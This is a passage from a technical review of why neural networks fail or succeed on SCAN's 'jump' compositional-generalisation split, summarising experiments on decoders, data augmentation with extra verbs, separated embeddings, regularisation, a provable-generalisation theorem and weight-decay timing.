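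When 36 of the 40 words had appeared with "thrice", the transformer gave a single copy of the correct symbol for all four remaining words in 82% of its 100 training runs. In SCAN terms, the networks from those runs ignored "thrice" and answered "jump thrice" with JUMP. That answer breaks Li and colleagues' rule, since it puts JUMP in response to more than one word. No training command with "thrice" had any of the four symbols in its answer, so the downward updates occurred here too, but they did not stop the transformer from writing those symbols.

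Jiang and colleagues' transformer mostly treated "jump" commands as versions of other longer commands, while Kharitonov and Chaabouni's treated its new combinations as versions of the isolated word. Both rules fit their training data but fail on new combinations, and only the first keeps the new action out of longer answers.

### Decoders that see their previous output

In the jump split's training data, the end marker always follows JUMP, whereas WALK, RUN, LOOK and LTURN each precede many different symbols. Each decoder step takes the previous output symbol as input, so the network could also learn to stop after JUMP regardless of the command.

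Bastings and colleagues suspected that strong decoders pick up misleading regularities of this general kind. They observed that SCAN does not require a network to remember what it has written, because a decoder can translate phrase by phrase, moving a pointer along the command and counting repetitions. They therefore expected a weaker decoder with attention to generalise better.

To test this, they removed the connections that carry the previous symbol into the decoder's state and its output layer. The decoder could still use its own earlier state and the attention over the command. The table gives average accuracy over three runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

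| Network with attention | Turn-left, previous output visible | Turn-left, removed | Jump, previous output visible | Jump, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 81.1 ± 14.7% | 92.0 ± 5.8% | 1.9 ± 1.2% | 2.7 ± 1.7% |
| GRU | 59.1 ± 16.8% | 90.8 ± 3.6% | 12.5 ± 6.6% | 0.7 ± 0.4% |
| LSTM | 83.8 ± 16.8% | 57.6 ± 3.8% | 9.7 ± 2.9% | 0.8 ± 0.5% |

On turn-left, the change helped the simple network and the GRU, as expected, but lowered the LSTM's score by 26 points. On jump, it had no clear effect on the simple network and removed nearly all of the GRU's and the LSTM's limited success. If a habit of stopping after JUMP were the main obstacle, hiding JUMP from the decoder should have raised these scores. Scores varied widely between runs, so the size of each difference is uncertain, especially on turn-left.

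The pattern changed when the training set included eight composed "jump" commands, whose longer answers contain JUMP. Removing the decoder's access to its previous output then raised accuracy on the remaining composed "jump" commands from 89.2% to 98.8% for the simple network, from 88.0% to 99.0% for the GRU, and from 62.2% to 86.1% for the LSTM. A decoder without this access seems to learn well from such examples, but it cannot make up for having none. This supports the explanation of the turn-left results, where training also showed the action in longer answers.

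Li and colleagues also withheld the previous output from a network they designed for composition, because they reasoned that output symbols carry information about the verbs. When they put it back, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 68.8% on jump and from 99.7% to 50.3% on turn-left. The effect of the previous output depends on what else the network can use, and this network already separated the choice of action from the order of actions, so the result does not carry over to ordinary decoders.

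### Whether the wrong rule lowers the loss quickly

Li and colleagues suggested that the wrong rule lowers the training loss quickly, but they gave no measurements to support this. If they are right, that speed could explain why a network settles on the wrong rule when another rule would eventually fit the training sentences equally well.

The rule alone could lower a network's initial loss by about 8%. With seven equally likely symbols, the loss at each position is log 7, or 1.95. Excluding JUMP leaves six, which lowers the loss to log 6, or 1.79. To reduce the loss further, the network must learn what the other words mean. A network learning the compositional rule would get the same 8% reduction, because JUMP is wrong for all those commands under either rule. A fast early fall in the loss therefore cannot show which rule the network is learning.

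Gandhi and Lake found that unused output symbols lost all their probability within a few iterations, which supports the claim that training quickly suppresses an unused output. Their result doesn't show that a network can't use JUMP for "jump twice", because training does use JUMP as an output and also trains the embedding of "jump".

Kharitonov and Chaabouni come closer to comparing the two kinds of rule directly. They first trained a network on the ambiguous data. Then they added the answers a chosen rule would give for the held-out inputs, one at a time, and retrained the network from the same starting weights after each addition. Before adding each answer, they recorded the network's loss on it. The sum of these losses is the rule's description length for that network. It is low if the network already predicts the answers or needs only a few of them to learn the pattern, so it partly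 reflects speed of learning.

In each cell of the table, the left number is the description length for repeating the symbol three times, and the right number is for writing it once.

| Network | 6 of 40 words seen with "thrice" | 24 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 656.9 / 157.6 | 238.5 / 89.4 | 42.7 / 38.6 |
| LSTM with attention | 659.9 / 164.4 | 263.3 / 157.8 | 62.3 / 70.9 |
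| Convolutional | 131.6 / 29.7 | 13.8 / 84.6 | 1.4 / 49.9 |
| Transformer | 1,235.0 / 53.9 | 586.2 / 26.5 | 147.8 / 6.4 |

With six words, all four networks learned the non-compositional rule more easily than the compositional one. With 36, the convolutional network and the LSTM with attention learned the compositional rule more easily, the LSTM without attention showed no significant preference, and the transformer still strongly favoured the non-compositional rule. Whether a wrong rule is easier to learn than the compositional one therefore depends on both the network and the data.

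The measurements don't confirm what Li and colleagues proposed. The non-compositional rule here is the one that keeps the new symbol and drops "thrice", and the losses come from answers revealed after the original training, not from the original training. A direct test would follow the probability of JUMP on held-out commands such as "jump twice" from the first update, and compare it with the probability on "walk twice". If the two fell together from the start, the network would be suppressing JUMP in longer commands whether or not they contained "jump".

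## How the training data decide which rule is learned

Some researchers have added a few composed "jump" commands to the jump split's training data, which shows the network directly what the test requires. Others have added new verbs but still shown "jump" only on its own. Both changes can raise accuracy from almost zero to around 90% or more, but only the second leaves the wrong rule consistent with the training data.

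### Adding composed "jump" commands

Lake and Baroni took the architecture that had done best on the jump split and retrained it with 8, 16 or 32 different composed "jump" commands in the training set. "Jump" and its combinations made up 10% of all presentations. The accuracies for 8, 16 and 32 commands are averages over five runs, each with a different selection. The last column is a calculation explained below.

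| Composed "jump" commands in training | Accuracy on new ones | Expected from reusing whole phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 4% |
| 8 | 38.3% | 36% |
| 16 | 77.8% | 57% |
| 32 | 88.4% | 82% |

The network's accuracy rose gradually as it was trained on more composed commands containing "jump", and after 32 examples it still failed on about 890 of the remaining commands. A learner with a single rule for all verbs would need only one such command to learn that "jump" works like "walk", and its accuracy would then go straight to nearly 100%. Lake and Baroni concluded that the network generalises well from examples, but not in the "all-or-nothing" way of a system that follows rules.

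An average can combine runs that learned the rule with runs that didn't. Two perfect runs and three complete failures, for example, would average 40%, close to the figure for eight commands. With 32 commands, every run must have had some success, because one complete failure among the five would have kept the average at or below 80%. At least one of those runs still made errors.

One possible explanation is that the network learned "jump" phrase by phrase. The word occurs in 21 phrases, such as "jump" and "jump around left twice". Suppose a network could handle only the "jump" phrases in its training examples, but could join them to any other familiar phrase. It would get the scores in the last column if those examples were chosen at random. The real network did much better than this at 16 commands and only slightly better at 8 and 32. Phrase-by-phrase learning would produce a gradual rise,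 but the calculation doesn't prove that the network learned this way.

Patel and colleagues showed more directly that refuting the wrong rule isn't enough. They replaced the one-word command "jump" in training with a single longer command, such as "jump twice" or "run twice after jump opposite left". JUMP now appeared in a longer answer, so the wrong rule no longer fitted the data, but accuracy stayed near zero.

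### Adding verbs while "jump" stays alone

In their main experiment, Patel and colleagues left "jump" isolated and added invented verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", each with its own action and the same grammar as "walk". They then sampled commands from the enlarged language and discarded every composed command with "jump". The training set was no larger than the original, and the test set stayed the same.

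Accuracy rose with the number of verbs for both the transformer and the LSTM, and became nearly perfect after a certain point. Results varied widely between runs when there were few verbs, and less when there were many. With 100 verbs, a training set of this size has only about 130 commands per verb, while the original has nearly 6,000 containing "walk". The networks did better even though they saw far fewer examples of each verb. The transformer could reach high accuracy with as few as 2,000 training commands in total.

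The result also holds for several isolated words at once. Patel and colleagues took a training set with 100 freely combining verbs and added nine more verbs that, like "jump", appeared only as one-word commands. Their best transformer correctly translated 94.5% of 77,060 composed commands with the ten isolated verbs. They also repeated the test with a single longer command in place of "jump", and accuracy rose from near zero to near perfect when the training set had 100 verbs.

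To find out what had changed inside the networks, Patel and colleagues measured how far the embedding of "jump" lay from those of the other verbs. The distance shrank as the number of verbs grew, whether they used Euclidean distance, Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences between entries) or cosine distance. The embedding thus moves closer as accuracy rises, but this doesn't establish that the shorter distance causes the better accuracy. They left open why training moves the embedding.

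A retraining experiment by Patel and colleagues comes closer to locating the cause. They first trained a transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, then trained it further on the original jump split. The network generalised very poorly when this second stage changed all the weights, but was nearly perfect on the test when they froze the encoder and decoder and trained only the embeddings and the output layer. The frozen weights already contained a way of applying "twice" or "around left" to a verb, so the second stage only had to find an embedding for "jump" that worked with them. When all the weights could change, nothing in the original data required the network to keep using that method for "jump".

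The number of verbs matters less if most of them are rare. In one set of experiments, Patel and colleagues gave 10% of the verbs 500 composed commands each, 30% ten each, and the rest one each. Models trained on these data generalised poorly. They generalised well, even with fairly few verbs, when the number of commands per verb rose linearly or quadratically from one verb to the next. An extra verb therefore seems to help only if it appears in several combinations.

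Larger transformers tended to do worse on the jump test, although every size was nearly perfect on the random split. Patel and colleagues tuned the other settings separately for each size, so a poor learning rate is unlikely to be the reason. Adding verbs to the training data reduced the larger models' disadvantage. Patel and colleagues suspect that a large network can memorise a data set as small as SCAN.

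Patel and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse on COGS, a data set in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. COGS has isolated words too, but it also has 80 verbs, 40 common nouns and 20 proper nouns that appear in many sentences. As they removed more of these frequent words while keeping the training set at 2,500 sentences, accuracy on the isolated words fell. This may partly explain why transformers score much higher on COGS than on the jump split.

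### How many words a function must combine with

Jiang and colleagues proposed two conditions for this kind of generalisation. They treat an expression such as "around left" as a function and the verb it modifies as its argument.

The first condition is that the function occurs with enough different arguments. In the jump split, "around left" combines only with "walk", "run", "look" and "turn". A network can store each of these four phrases whole, without learning what "around left" contributes to them.

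The second condition is that the training data must link the new argument to the familiar ones. The new word may share many functions with one familiar word, as "right" does with "left" in the "around right" test, or it may share one function with many familiar words. Only the second kind of link is possible for "jump", because its only function is as a complete command, and just three other verbs share that function.

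To test these ideas, Jiang and colleagues wrote a procedure that adds arguments automatically. It finds pairs of a word and an output symbol that always occur together, such as "walk" and WALK. It then makes numbered copies of both, so "walk left twice" yields a new example, "walk0 left twice", whose output is LTURN WALK0 LTURN WALK0. They added 15 new words, five copies of each of three original words. The procedure never creates a composed command with "jump" itself.

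| Network | Jump, original data | Jump, with new words | "Around right", original data | "Around right", with new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.58% | 3.34% | 10.33% | 97.67% |
| Transformer | 3.49% | 63.65% | 19.86% | 84.50% |

The transformer improved greatly on both tests and almost stopped making errors in which only the verb was wrong. Most of its remaining errors were in the structure of the answer. The LSTM improved greatly only on "around right", where "left" and "right" already share many functions. This fits the second condition, but the hypotheses require a "sufficient" number of words without specifying how many, and that number evidently depends on the network.

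Adding more words did not always raise the score. On the development data, which were used to choose the stage of training, the transformer's score rose from 3.2% with no copies to 21.7% with one copy of each original word, 77.2% with two and 77.6% with three, then fell to 55.9% with four and was 62.8% with five. The standard deviations with copies were between 8 and 17 points, so the drop after three copies may be due to chance.

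Another test checked whether models had learned about verbs in general or only about "jump". Two earlier augmentation methods recombine pieces of the training commands, which can produce composed commands with "jump". Jiang and colleagues took training sets made by each method, added a new word, "dax", that appeared only on its own, and tested the models on longer commands containing it.

| Training data for the transformer | Composed "jump" commands | Composed "dax" commands |
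|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| Recombination, first method | 87% | 6.3% |
| Recombination, second method | 88% | 7.9% |
| New words | 63.7% | 65.4% |

The transformer learned to use "jump" from the recombined data, but almost nothing it learned carried over to the next isolated word. The new words gave a lower score on "jump" and about the same score on "dax". A model can therefore score high on the jump split after training on data that would leave it with the same failure on any other verb.

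Adding new words did not help models handle new sentence structures. Jiang and colleagues found that it brought no improvement on the MCD splits, in which familiar words combine into unfamiliar patterns. On COGS, it raised the transformer's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 80.1%, but accuracy was still below 1% on sentences with new kinds of phrase or deeper nesting.

### Variety, size and repetition

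In Jiang's experiments, the training set grew along with the number of words, so either could have caused the improvement. Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023), in *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, tried to separate the two. They first extended the augmentation while keeping the number of training steps constant. The transformer's accuracy on the jump split was 3.5% with the original data, 77.4% with data augmented to twice the original size, 99.7% at 20 times and 99.9% at 200 times.

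They then used the "around right" test to compare the effects of variety and dataset size. With twice the data, the transformer scored 73.0%. It scored 96.1% when the same amount of data was spread over the larger vocabulary of the 20-fold set, and 99.4% on the full 20-fold set, so variety accounted for most of the gain. On GeoQuery, a collection of human-written geography questions, enlarging the vocabulary without adding data lowered accuracy slightly, from 45.9% to 43.6%. Each word then appeared in fewer examples, which may have cancelled the benefit of having more words.

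Zhou and colleagues explain these results as a competition between memorising whole examples and learning how their parts combine. Every new example adds to what a network must memorise, but the rules for combining words stay the same. As the data become more varied, a low training loss therefore becomes harder to reach by memorising than by learning the rules. Larger data sets also repeat each example less often, so the network has fewer chances to memorise it.

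One experiment tested the effect of repetition on GeoQuery. For the first fifth of the steps, the network trained on only 20% of the examples. The rest were added gradually until the set was complete at 80% of the steps. This lowered accuracy from 42.4% to 24.8%, and to 1.7% when the early subset contained only 20% of the basic words. The network eventually trained on every example, so the damage came from the early repetition.

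Another experiment suggests that Jiang's first condition isn't strictly necessary. Zhou and colleagues made 200 copies of the entire vocabulary, including function words, and rewrote the whole data set with each copy, so that "walk around left" became, for example, "walk2 around2 left2". Copied words combined only with words from the same copy, so no function gained any new arguments. Accuracy on "around right" still rose from 19.9% to 95.5%. This improvement is expected if the rule a network learns depends on how hard the data are to memorise, but not if it depends on the number of arguments per function.

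Simple training examples helped more than difficult ones in an enlarged version of SCAN that had more verbs and allowed unlimited conjunctions. On a jump test in this language, the transformer scored 16.7% when training commands could have up to 500 words and 47.3% when the limit was 62. Limiting each command to two different verbs also raised the score, to 49.1%. Long commands with many verbs give the network more possible explanations for each output symbol. But long examples help with a different task, translating commands twice as long as any in training.

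Zhou and colleagues compared training on the easiest quarter of the examples in human-written data sets, the hardest quarter and an equal mixture. The easiest examples gave the worst results, probably because they covered too little of the language. The mixture did best on only one of the three data sets, the one with a compositional test, where it scored 39.4% against 38.4% for the hardest examples. With three runs and standard deviations of about one point, that difference could be due to chance.

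### Whether more verbs make the test easier

A sceptic could object that these experiments make the test easier, because 100 verbs are much stronger evidence than three that "jump" can combine with other words. A network that succeeds with 100 verbs might still fail to make the inference from three.

Patel and colleagues reply that their changes to the training data do not remove the essential difficulty. "Jump" still appears only once, by itself, and JUMP never occurs in a longer answer, so the wrong rule fits the new data as well as it fitted the old.

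Patel and colleagues contrast this with a method by Shi and colleagues, who added new input words that all meant JUMP and included composed commands with "jump". To show how much a familiar output helps, Patel and colleagues changed the meaning of "jump" to WALK throughout the original split. The transformer then scored nearly 100%, although "jump" still appeared only in isolation in training. The task was easier because "jump" and "walk" now had the same output, so the network could give them similar embeddings. The result also helps explain the high scores on turn-left, since it shows that a familiar action can be enough for a high score even when the input word appears only in isolation.

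Adding verbs makes the absence of composed "jump" commands less surprising. In a language with 100 other freely combining verbs, such commands would make up about 2% of all commands instead of 36.9%. Each training command without "jump" would then multiply the odds in favour of a restriction by 1.02 instead of 1.58. But 700 such commands would still multiply the odds by a million, and the training set has about 13,000. A learner that treated the data as a random sample would still reject composed "jump" commands, so adding verbs can't explain why the networks accept them.

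The failure on skewed data also counts against the objection, since those training sets contained extra verbs too. But the objection is right that the networks need much more variety than people do. In Lake, Linzen and Baroni's experiment, most participants generalised from three other colour words and 14 instructions. Patel and colleagues accept that standard networks have a weaker bias towards composition than models designed for it.

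### Why variety can weaken a shortcut

For one simple task, mathematicians can calculate how much variety a network needs. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies sequences in which a trigger word occurs twice. After the second trigger, the network must predict the answer, which is the word that followed the first trigger. In training, the number of irrelevant words before the first trigger always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. With three in each place, the triggers are at positions 4 and 9, and the answer is at position 5.

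Two methods fit these data perfectly. An induction head, a mechanism in a transformer's attention, finds the earlier trigger and copies the word after it. A positional shortcut copies the word at position (*T* + 1)/2, where *T* is the position of the second trigger. The shortcut fails when the two gaps have different lengths.

Let *q*_ℓ be the share of training sequences with gaps of length ℓ. What decides between the two methods is the max-sum ratio:

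*R* = max_ℓ (*q*_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ_ℓ (*q*_ℓ / ℓ)

The formula for *R* comes from the first gradient steps. Sequences with gaps of length ℓ strengthen a positional link specific to that length, such as the link from position 9 to position 5, by an amount roughly proportional to *q*_ℓ / ℓ. They also strengthen a general link, from a trigger to the word after its earlier occurrence, which is the same for every length. The numerator is therefore the strength of the strongest positional link, and the denominator is the strength of the general link. *R* is 1 if all gaps have length 3 and 0.27 if lengths from 3 to 8 are equally common.

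Kawata and colleagues proved that the network generalises when *R* is below one threshold and fails on some sequences when *R* is above another. Both thresholds are proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of different trigger words. More trigger words therefore make the general rule harder to learn, because each word has its own link, which receives only part of the training signal. Variety helps when it divides the signal for the shortcut, but here it hurts because it divides the signal for the general rule.

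The proof covers a one-layer transformer that receives the previous word as part of each input and is trained with one large gradient step on each of its two weight matrices. In experiments with a three-layer transformer and ordinary training, greater variety again led to better generalisation, but the transition was less sharp. Kawata and colleagues did not study SCAN, but by analogy, adding verbs to it could divide the training signal among many phrases such as "walk twice" while they all still strengthened a shared rule for "twice". This would work only if the network represented the verbs similarly enough to share the rule.

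### When visible data constrain a held-out case

In the jump split, a wrong answer to "jump twice" never affects the training loss. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) designed a task where the loss depends indirectly on the held-out case. The networks predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its neighbours.

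Gray hid some entries of the rule by ignoring the network's errors wherever the corresponding patterns of cells occurred. The network predicted four steps, using each prediction as the input for the next. A wrong value for a hidden entry could therefore cause errors one step later in cells that counted towards the loss. In a separate calculation for a rule of this kind, one step never determined the hidden values, but two steps always did.

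In one experiment, Gray hid eight of a rule's 32 entries. To recover them, the network needed indirect evidence and a training procedure that could use it. All ten runs recovered the entries when gradients could pass through the predicted probabilities at every step, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. When the network predicted only one step, none of the ten runs succeeded, and average accuracy was 63.1%, about what guessing the most common value would give.

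The result also depended on how much of the rule was visible in the training data. With 14 of the 32 entries hidden, accuracy was 99.8%, but with 16 hidden it fell to 55.3% and no run succeeded. The limit is not the same for every rule, since accuracy on a second rule of the same size was still 97.1% with 24 entries hidden. Outcomes also varied with the random starting weights. For a smaller rule with one of its eight entries hidden, 47 of 60 longer runs succeeded.

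Gray also tested combinations of familiar operations, which are closer to SCAN. A transformer received numbers from a calculation with two operators, and had to name the operators and write out a further calculation with them. The seven operators formed 49 ordered pairs, and Gray held out each pair in turn. Accuracy on the held-out pair averaged 41.8% and ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%, although the networks scored 88–94% on the pairs they had trained on.

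The training examples contained enough information to score much higher than the transformer did. Gray used a program that estimated each operator's effects from those examples and then tried every pair. It scored at least 99.2% on each of the seven held-out pairs for which he lists results. The program assumes that an operator works the same way in every calculation, which the transformer had to learn. Gray suggests that the transformer sometimes learned an approximation that was good enough for the training pairs, especially with operators that discard information. The right shift, for example, drops a number's last binary digit, so two different inputs give the same result.

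## How architecture and regularisation change the rule

Other researchers have left the training data of the jump split unchanged and altered the network or its training objective. Their experiments test whether networks fail because nothing in training makes them process "jump" like the other verbs. If so, a network designed or trained to process all the verbs in the same way should succeed on the same data.

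### Choosing a word and translating it separately

Li and colleagues built such a design. They assumed that an answer in SCAN has two parts that a network can learn independently, namely which actions it contains and how they are ordered. The training data show what "jump" means and, separately, what "twice" does to the order. If each part depends only on its own information, the probability of the whole answer is a product of two probabilities that training can make high:

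*P*(actions, order | command) = *P*(actions | word meanings) × *P*(order | word functions)

Each word therefore has two embeddings of eight numbers each. The function embedding helps decide which word to translate next, and the primitive embedding determines the translation. The model works as follows:

1. An LSTM encoder and decoder read only the function embeddings.
2. At each step, the decoder computes an attention weight for every word in the command.
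3. The model computes the weighted sum of the words' primitive embeddings. If one word has nearly all the weight, the sum is almost equal to that word's embedding.
4. A single layer turns this sum into a probability for each output symbol.

The command also ends with a marker, which the model translates into the marker that ends the answer. "Jump twice" therefore takes three steps:

| Step | Word with most of the weight | Output |
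|---|---|---|
| 1 | jump | JUMP |
| 2 | jump | JUMP |
| 3 | end marker | end marker |

The command "walk twice" trains the decoder to pick the first word, the first word again, and then the end marker. The decoder will do the same for "jump twice" if the function embedding of "jump" is close enough to that of "walk". The primitive embedding of "jump", which was trained on the one-word command, then supplies JUMP. Li and colleagues plotted a trained model's attention weights for one composed "jump" command and found that the weights fell on the right words.

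Having two embeddings does not guarantee this result, because the function embedding of "jump" could still end up unlike that of any other verb. Li and colleagues therefore limited how much information the embeddings can carry. During training, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every number in both embeddings. They also added a penalty on the size of the embeddings to the loss:

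*L* = *L*(prediction) + 0.01 × (size of primitive embeddings + size of function embeddings)

The noise blurs small differences, so the network can reliably distinguish two words only if their embeddings are far apart. That requires large numbers, which the penalty discourages. The function embeddings of "walk" and "twice" have to differ, because the two words affect the order in different ways. "Walk" and "jump" can share a function embedding, because for both one-word commands the weight has to be on the first word and then on the end marker. Only their primitive embeddings have to differ.

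A regularisation penalty can make training favour one of two rules that fit the training sentences equally well. A network that treats "jump" differently from other verbs may have the same prediction loss as one that treats all verbs alike, but it incurs an extra penalty for a distinction that improves none of its training answers.

The model averaged 98.8% on the jump split over five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and 99.7% on turn-left. Its LSTM was small, with states of 16 numbers in the encoder and 32 in the decoder, so the improvement didn't come from a larger network.

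### Removing parts of the model

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the design to find out which ones mattered.

| Version | Jump | Turn-left |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 98.8 ± 1.4% | 99.7 ± 0.4% |
| One embedding per word instead of two | 63.4 ± 36.3% | 55.7 ± 31.5% |
| No noise or penalty on primitive embeddings | 79.8 ± 11.3% | 99.9 ± 0.1% |
| No noise or penalty on function embeddings | 29.5 ± 36.3% | 99.6 ± 1.0% |
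| No noise or penalty on either | 14.1 ± 23.2% | 64.0 ± 40.0% |

Separate embeddings without noise or a penalty reached only 14.1% on jump, close to the 12.5% that Bastings and colleagues got from an ordinary GRU with attention, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the success. A single embedding with noise and a penalty did better, at 63.4%, but individual runs varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 points.

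Removing the noise and penalty from the function embeddings lowered accuracy on jump by 69 points, while removing them from the primitive embeddings lowered it by only 19. This supports the explanation that the main difficulty is learning the role of "jump" in a sentence, rather than its translation, which the one-word command provides. On turn-left, regularising either kind of embedding was enough, perhaps because "turn" and "left" each occur in other training commands.

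On the SCAN split where the test answers are longer than any in training, the model scored 20.3%, no better than the 20.8% of the best network from 2018. The model was also trained on the 14 instructions with invented words that Lake, Linzen and Baroni had given to people. Its accuracy was 95.0% on eight of the test instructions and 76.0% on all ten, so it always failed the other two. Li and colleagues explain that those two require generalising to new syntax, which their method does not address.

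### Syntactic Attention

Russin and colleagues arrived at a similar separation in the same year, inspired by research on separate brain systems for grammar and word meaning. Their model, Syntactic Attention, also translates a weighted sum of word meanings. One stream computes each word's meaning without using any other word. The other reads the command in both directions with an LSTM, and its output determines only the attention weights.

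Russin and colleagues' model uses dropout but adds no noise or size penalty to its embeddings. Its success without them may be due to how it represents positions. The grammatical code for a position comes from the LSTM's states at the neighbouring words, not from its state at the word itself. With a one-layer encoder, the first position in "jump twice" would have the same code as the first position in "walk twice". The model's encoder has two layers, so the code can still contain some information about the word.

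In the first five runs, the model averaged 91.1% on the jump split. Because the scores varied, Russin and colleagues trained it 25 times, and the mean fell to 78.4%, with a median of 91.0%. Most runs were nearly perfect, but a few failed badly. Russin and colleagues suggest that small differences in how a network encodes "jump" in its one training context can have large effects in longer commands. An average over five runs can therefore be unreliable, and most published scores on this split are based on five runs or fewer.

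Russin and colleagues broke the separation in two ways, with five runs each:

- **Word meanings depend on context.** A second LSTM processed the meanings, so the code for "jump" could change with the words around it. Accuracy fell to 42.3%, with a standard deviation of 32.7 points.
- **Grammatical information reaches the output.** The layer that chooses the action received the grammatical codes as well as the meanings. Accuracy averaged 88.7%, with a standard deviation of 14.2 points.

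The second change did no clear harm, since 88.7% is above the original model's mean of 78.4%. Russin and colleagues suspect that the network largely ignored the extra information because translating from the word meanings was easier. Strict separation therefore seems unnecessary, as long as the network has a code for "jump" that stays the same in every command. When the code depends on context, "jump" before "twice" can get a code that the output layer has never learned to translate.

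### Convolutional networks

Dessì and Baroni reached their 69.2% on the jump split with a convolutional machine-translation network that they had not adapted to SCAN. The network reached 56.7% on the "around right" split. Both figures are averages over five runs, using the best of about 2,500 combinations of settings for each split. The settings that did best across all the splits gave 60.7% on jump.

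These scores show that a network can generalise to many composed "jump" commands without an explicit separation between order and meaning. But the decoder's attention takes weighted sums over both the encoder's outputs and the original word embeddings, which ignore context, so the embedding of "jump" can reach the decoder unchanged. This may contribute to the network's advantage over recurrent networks, although Dessì and Baroni did not test that explanation. They found that restricting attention to some of the decoder's layers usually lowered accuracy on the "jump" and "around right" splits but made little difference on the random split.

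The network followed neither the compositional rule nor the wrong rule consistently. For example, it translated "jump left after walk" correctly but left out the jump in "jump left after run". Its errors were spread fairly evenly across the vocabulary, so they did not come from a failure to learn one particular word, such as "thrice". Dessì and Baroni concluded that a network can generalise to a considerable degree without anything like rule-based reasoning.

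### A condition for guaranteed success

Yuanpeng Li, who led the 2019 work, later looked for the conditions under which success on the training data guarantees success on new combinations. The main theorem of *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* treats a network as a set of components, each of which computes one value from others. It compares the network with a reference, which is a correct step-by-step computation of the answers. In the test, every step of the reference must receive only inputs that it has already received in training. The theorem has three conditions:

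- **Structural alignment.** The network's components connect in the same way as the steps of the reference.
- **Unambiguous representation.** On the training data, no internal value of the network corresponds to two different values in the reference.
- **Minimised representation.** On the training data, the network has no more distinct internal values than the reference has, so each reference value corresponds to just one of them.

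The paper illustrates them with a task that has three inputs, each 0 or 1. The answer is (*x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂) ⊕ *x*₃, where ⊕ (exclusive or, XOR) gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Training covers six of the eight possible combinations of inputs.

| *x*₁, *x*₂ | *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ | Answer if *x*₃ = 0 | Answer if *x*₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 (held out) | 0 |
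| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 (held out) | 1 |

The pair 1, 0 resembles "jump" because training shows it in only one context. An aligned network first computes an internal value *h* from *x*₁ and *x*₂, then combines *h* with *x*₃. If it uses the same *h* for 1, 0 as for 0, 1, then in the held-out case its second component receives an input it has already learned to answer correctly. If *h* differs for each of the four pairs, the network can still fit the training data, but in the held-out case the second component receives a new input and could give either answer.

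The training data also have to leave no ambiguity about *h*. If training also leaves out the inputs 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, the network can fit the four remaining examples by setting *h* equal to *x*₂, and it would then get both of the original test cases wrong.

In 25 runs, a network that met all three conditions got both test cases right every time. An ordinary network that processed all three inputs together fitted the training data but got both test cases wrong every time. So did versions without the noise and size penalty or without the two extra training examples.

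The proof that the conditions are sufficient follows the computation from input to output. The first component receives familiar inputs, so it produces a familiar value. Because internal values and reference values correspond one to one, the next component also receives a familiar combination, and the same reasoning applies to each later component up to the answer.

### What the theorem doesn't say about ordinary training

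The theorem also states that the three conditions are necessary for a network to "provably" generalise. This claim assumes that a network provably generalises only if every component received its test inputs during training, or some equivalent condition holds. Li's reason for assuming this is that the training loss cannot otherwise distinguish right rules from wrong ones.

With this assumption, the proof of necessity is short, because the successful network's own computation qualifies as a reference and the network is aligned with itself. The theorem therefore does not show that a network has to copy the structure a linguist would give a sentence. Li verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but this confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

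The theorem doesn't predict that ordinary networks will fail. Li points out that nobody can prove failure is certain, because a network could start with the right weights by chance. The theorem concerns guarantees, not measured accuracy, so it isn't contradicted by Patel and colleagues' networks, which came close to a perfect score after training on many added verbs. It also can't explain why convolutional networks reach 69.2% rather than 20% or 100%.

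Nor does the theorem prove that training will find weights that meet the conditions. Noise and a size penalty encourage compact internal codes by limiting the information that each number can carry. The limit is

*C* = ½ log₂(1 + *P*/α)

bits, where *P* is the average squared value of the numbers and α is the variance of the noise. With α = 1, the limit is 2 bits if *P* is 15, half a bit if *P* is 1, and about 0.07 bits if *P* is 0.1. The guarantee holds only if this pressure reduces each component's entropy, a measure of how much its output varies, to the minimum that the training data allow.

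Li applied the theorem to the 2019 model with two simplifying assumptions: that attention always falls on exactly one word, and that training commands with the same sequence of function codes have answers of the same length. In a computer search, the four verbs shared one function code whenever the entropy was as low as the training data allow. "Jump twice" therefore produces the same attention weights as "walk twice".

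This proof groups words in a way that doesn't match the grammar. It gives "left", "right" and "around" the same code as the verbs, and gives "and" the same code as "thrice". The model can still work out the structure of every command from the order of these codes. A network can therefore generalise correctly without having learned the word classes that people would use.

### Initial weights and weight decay

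The methods above change particular parts of a network. A more general approach is to favour small weights throughout the network, using weight decay and a small initialisation scale (the size of the random weights at the start of training). Ali, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that small initial weights and enough weight decay lead transformers to learn a rule for combining operations instead of memorising combinations.

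Ali used the task from that study to test when weight decay matters. Each of eight symbols stands for a fixed reordering of 16 items. The network receives an item and two symbols and must apply the two reorderings in turn. It trains on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of symbols and is tested on the other 19.

Ali trained two-layer transformers for 20,000 steps and applied weight decay during 5,000 of those steps. The accuracies are averages over three or four runs.

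| Steps with weight decay | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 15.1% |
| 0 to 5,000 | 15.1% |
| 100 to 5,100 | 60.7% |
| 400 to 5,400 | 92.8% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 93.1% |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 73.5% |
| All 20,000, at a quarter of the strength | 91.2% |

Applying weight decay for a quarter of training can thus work as well as applying it throughout, if it comes at the right time. In a separate experiment with constant weight decay, accuracy was high only at moderate strengths.

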